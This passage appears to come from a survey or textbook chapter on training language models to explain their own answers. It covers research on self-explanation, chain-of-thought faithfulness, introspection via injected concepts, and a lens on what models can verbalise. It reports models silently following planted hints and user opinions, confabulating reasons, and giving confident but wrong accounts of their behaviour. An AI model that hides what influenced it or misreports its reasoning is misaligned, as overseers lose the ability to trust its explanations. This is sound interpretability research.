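CHIVE's three tools examine a model from outside, but researchers can also train the model itself to explain its answers better. Ordinary training examples can't teach this, because the people who write them don't know why the model gave its answers. But researchers can measure some facts about a model, such as whether its answer changes when they delete a sentence from the prompt. They can then ask the model, "If that sentence were removed, would your answer change?" and use the measured result as the correct answer.

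Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with three kinds of measurement. They trained a language model, the *explainer*, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p\bigl(T(q)\mid q\bigr)\right]$$

where $q$ is a question about the target model, $T(q)$ is the measured answer written as a sentence, and $p$ is the probability the explainer gives that sentence. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The explainer can start as a copy of the target or as a different model, so the researchers could test whether a model explains itself better than an outsider does.

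### Three questions with measured answers

The researchers trained a model, the explainer, to describe what its own features encode. They used SAE features from Llama-3.1-8B, about 131,000 per layer, with the features' existing AI-written labels as the target answers. Each feature's direction replaces one token in the explainer's prompt, much as an activation does in an NLA. A judge model then compared the explainer's descriptions of 1,550 new features with their labels.

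Qwen3-8B was the target model for testing explanations of the effects of internal changes. The researchers gave it prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" with a list of possible answers, and copied in an activation from its run on "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether this would change the answer, and to what.

To find out which input words mattered, researchers gave Qwen3-8B exam questions followed by a line such as "Hint: The answer is B". They trained the explainer model on 12,642 of these questions to predict Qwen's answer without the hint.

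| Score out of 100 | Target explains itself | Another model explains it | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a feature encodes (similarity to its label) | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| What an internal change would do (exact match) | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| What removing the hint would do (exact match) | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The other model was Qwen for the question about features and Llama for the remaining two. Training made a large difference in every row. Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, but the answer changed on two thirds of the test questions.

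The feature scores depend on unreliable labels. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero and attributed about 44% to poor labels and only about 27% to the explainer's mistakes. For example, one feature that was active on phrases like "rather than" and "not" was labelled as representing technical terms about computation, while the explainer correctly described it as representing comparisons and contrasts.

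### Training on CHIVE's experiments

*Would this change your answer?* also used CHIVE's investigations, which cover a much wider range of causes than planted hints do, as training data. The model reads a conversation containing one of its own responses and has to say, yes or no, whether one of CHIVE's claims about an edit is true. The measured result determines the correct answer.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Claude Opus had investigated the smaller model, while the larger one investigated itself so that any improvement could not come from a stronger model's knowledge.

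They then tested both models on planted hints, which were not part of this training. In one test, users gave their own opinion of whether someone in a story had behaved badly. In the other, exam questions contained cues such as a professor's view. The cue had changed the model's answer in half the cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These accuracies follow from the published rates of correct and false "yes" answers:

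| Accuracy at judging whether the hint mattered | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8, reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cues | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cues | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Training helped in all four cases. The larger model still answered "no" far too often, and its probabilities ranked the cases better than its yes-or-no answers did. Opus may have had extra help on the exam questions, because answers the cue did not change were more likely to be correct.

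Both models also improved substantially on ordinary behaviours held back from training. Their AUC came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's, even on conversations from a source they had not trained on. With claims about vague causes, which the main evaluation leaves out, the trained Qwen3-8B slightly beat Opus (0.848 against 0.822). Opus had no access to Qwen's internals, so a model can evidently do this well just by knowing how models tend to behave.

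A yes-or-no answer is useful only to someone who already suspects a cause, so the researchers also trained the models to write out the causes of a behaviour and the experiments that supported each one. The results were weaker. When the models were asked why they had given their answers in the hint tests, the larger model's accuracy at citing the hint only when it had affected the answer rose from 59% to 68%. The small model's accuracy didn't improve, as it had learned to mention the hint whether or not it had mattered. On questions that included a user's opinion, it cited the opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had affected its answer and in 82% of those where it hadn't.

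On the ordinary behaviours, the written explanations helped weak models predict the effect of an edit, but strong models predicted it more accurately from the transcript alone. The trained models' explanations named specific edits with confidence and were often wrong.

### From planted cues to ordinary questions

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trains a model on the reasoning it writes before answering. A second model reads this reasoning and predicts how the first would answer a changed version of the question. If the prediction is right, the reasoning becomes a positive example. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, for example to state that it relied on a cue, and is trained on a version that leads to the right prediction.

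With planted cues, they measured how well the reader could detect that a cue had changed the answer:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}$$

TPR is the share of influenced answers that the reader catches, and FPR is the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. A reader that catches 64% and wrongly flags 19% scores $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.81}$, or 0.72. A reader that never reports an influence scores zero because its TPR is zero.

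Training raised this score by about 35 points. In one example, the model had to judge someone who ate a doughnut their husband was saving, and the user suggested it was no big deal. The trained model wrote that people would typically condemn the act, then added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and agreed with the user. It had given the same answer before training, but now a reader could see why.

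Hase and Potts also tried more ordinary changes, such as asking about the least of something instead of the most, or about a different substance. With these changes, the reader's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning. Accuracy did not rise on a fifth dataset, a general knowledge test.

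The 35 and the 2 are on different scales. The cue score starts low because untrained models seldom mention cues, whereas the reader could already predict around three quarters of the answers to ordinary questions. Still, the model can improve on planted cues by learning to say when it is following a suggestion, while no single habit would make its reasoning about mineral mixtures predict its answers about gas mixtures. Hase and Potts trained separate models for planted cues and ordinary questions and found no transfer between them. Even a small change to the cue mattered, as the score rose from 34 to 72 with cues that argued for an option but only from 53 to 57 with cues that argued against one.

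### Access to itself or knowledge of models

A model that explains its own behaviour well may be using information about its internal processes, or it may have learned from the training data how similar models behave. Researchers call the first possibility *privileged access*. The usual test is to train a second model on the same facts about the first model and see whether the first model explains its own behaviour better than the second does.

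In Li and colleagues' experiments, models had an advantage in explaining themselves on all three questions. For features, this advantage seems to come mostly from the explainer and the target representing activations in the same format. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model whose activations are very similar to Llama-3.1-8B's, described Llama-3.1-8B's features just as well as that model itself did (77.0). The far larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 when it had to learn from scratch how to convert the target's activations into its own format, and 74.1 when the researchers had aligned the two formats beforehand.

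For internal changes, Li and colleagues also trained Qwen without showing it the activation they were copying in. It still scored 59.9, compared with 64.0 with the activation and 54.1 for Llama, so Qwen got most of its score without seeing the activation it was supposed to explain. General patterns could account for some of this. In the training data for Llama, for example, changing the last token of the city's name altered the answer 92% of the time in the first eight layers, but only 36% of the time in the last eight.

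Qwen has another advantage on the hint question. Llama has to guess how a different model would answer without the hint, while Qwen can ignore the hint and answer the question. This uses Qwen's own workings, but it is closer to redoing the task than to looking back at how Qwen did it.

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) reports better evidence that trained explanations can depend on a model's own computation. Training changes the model, so the answers it is trained to give about its behaviour gradually go out of date. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on facts about its original behaviour and penalised changes to its ordinary answers, but some changed anyway. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on hint questions, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals. A model that had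 only memorised its training answers would have described its old behaviour.

They also copied activations between prompts and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.53 and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. The explanation therefore seems to reuse part of the computation behind the answer, though the same pattern would appear if the model silently answered the question again.

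The self-advantage disappeared on CHIVE's more varied behaviours. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 claims about themselves and the same number about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The researchers suggest that the effect may be fragile, or may need more data to appear on a broader task. Another possibility is that the models had no shortcut for predicting themselves. A model can quickly work out its answer to a multiple-choice question, but it can't internally write thirty long responses to an edited prompt and count how many contain a mistake.

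Other tests also disagree, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on the same behaviour. In another, by Song and colleagues, a model's judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched the probabilities it gave those sentences no better than other models' judgements did. On balance, most of the improvement from training seems to be better knowledge of behaviour, with some real self-access on questions the model can settle by answering them again.

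### Reporting an injected concept

Experimenters can test a model's access to its own activations more directly by adding something to them and asking the model about it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested several Claude models that had no special training for the task. To get the direction to inject for a word such as "bread", Lindsey took the activation after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one.

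Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time, at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, the standard models never claimed to detect one. Adding the same directions while asking unrelated questions didn't make the model say "yes" more often, so the injections weren't simply making it more likely to agree. In successful trials, it reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own text.

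Even a correct report may contain invented details. When researchers injected a direction for text in capitals into Opus 4.1, the model correctly connected it with loudness or shouting. It also called the injected thought "overly intense", which nothing in the experiment supports.

A variant of the experiment is closer to a user asking "why did you say that?" Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey added the "bread" direction to the model's activations before the word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Adding it after the word didn't have this effect. So the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, but it then made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

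These abilities depend heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied any injection, although its middle layers contained clear signs of one, which faded towards the final layers. A chatbot's denial is therefore weak evidence that no injection occurred. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false alarms by only 0.6%. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, conclude that the ability emerges mainly through the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

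### Which contents a model can put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for the part of an activation that a model can report. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for speech and reasoning once it enters a shared workspace that many parts of the brain can read. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

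The method measures how a small change to an activation would affect the words a model produces then or later. For each layer $\ell$, it averages this effect over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{scores} = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at token $t$, $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last-layer activation at the same token or a later one, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is a score for every word in the vocabulary. Averaging picks out what an activation inclines the model to say across contexts, rather than its effect in just one. The researchers call the method the *Jacobian lens*. An activation's *J-space* part is the best approximation to it that uses only a few of the lens's word directions, usually at most 25.

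In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby". This is not very surprising, because the directions are chosen for their effect on the model's words.

A harder test split the activation for a concept into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the concept's variance, but swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%, and even that effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. Most of what the model represents about a concept is therefore hard for it to report directly.

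A model can also use information without holding it in a form it can report. In one example, the next word of a passage had to be an adjective. Sonnet 4.5 supplied one when asked to continue the passage, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. It did appear when the model was asked which part of speech would come next. A justification may therefore draw on a description that the model formed only when asked to explain, after it had written the answer. Claude's false account of how it adds might have a similar cause, though that is a guess.

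The lens is limited as a source of explanations because it covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary can express as a single token, and because a list of words doesn't show which one caused the answer.

The paper also found that training what a model would say about itself can change what it does. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new concepts from the J-space mostly undid the improvement. Training a chatbot to explain its answers may therefore change how it answers. Guo and colleagues used a penalty to limit this drift.

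### Explanations that only models have read

None of the four training studies tested its explanations on users. Guo and colleagues compared them with measured behaviour, while Hase and Potts, like the CHIVE researchers, had language models read them. In Li and colleagues' study, one person compared 100 pairs of feature descriptions to check the judge model and agreed with it on 64.

Li and colleagues hope that explanations given in the conversation will help people who couldn't use an interpretability tool. They also warn that such explanations could make users overestimate how trustworthy a model is, and advise checking them against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. The CHIVE results make this warning more pressing. The trained explanations helped weak models that read them, so they might also help people who struggle to interpret a long conversation. But those people would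 also struggle to notice when a confident explanation gave the wrong cause.
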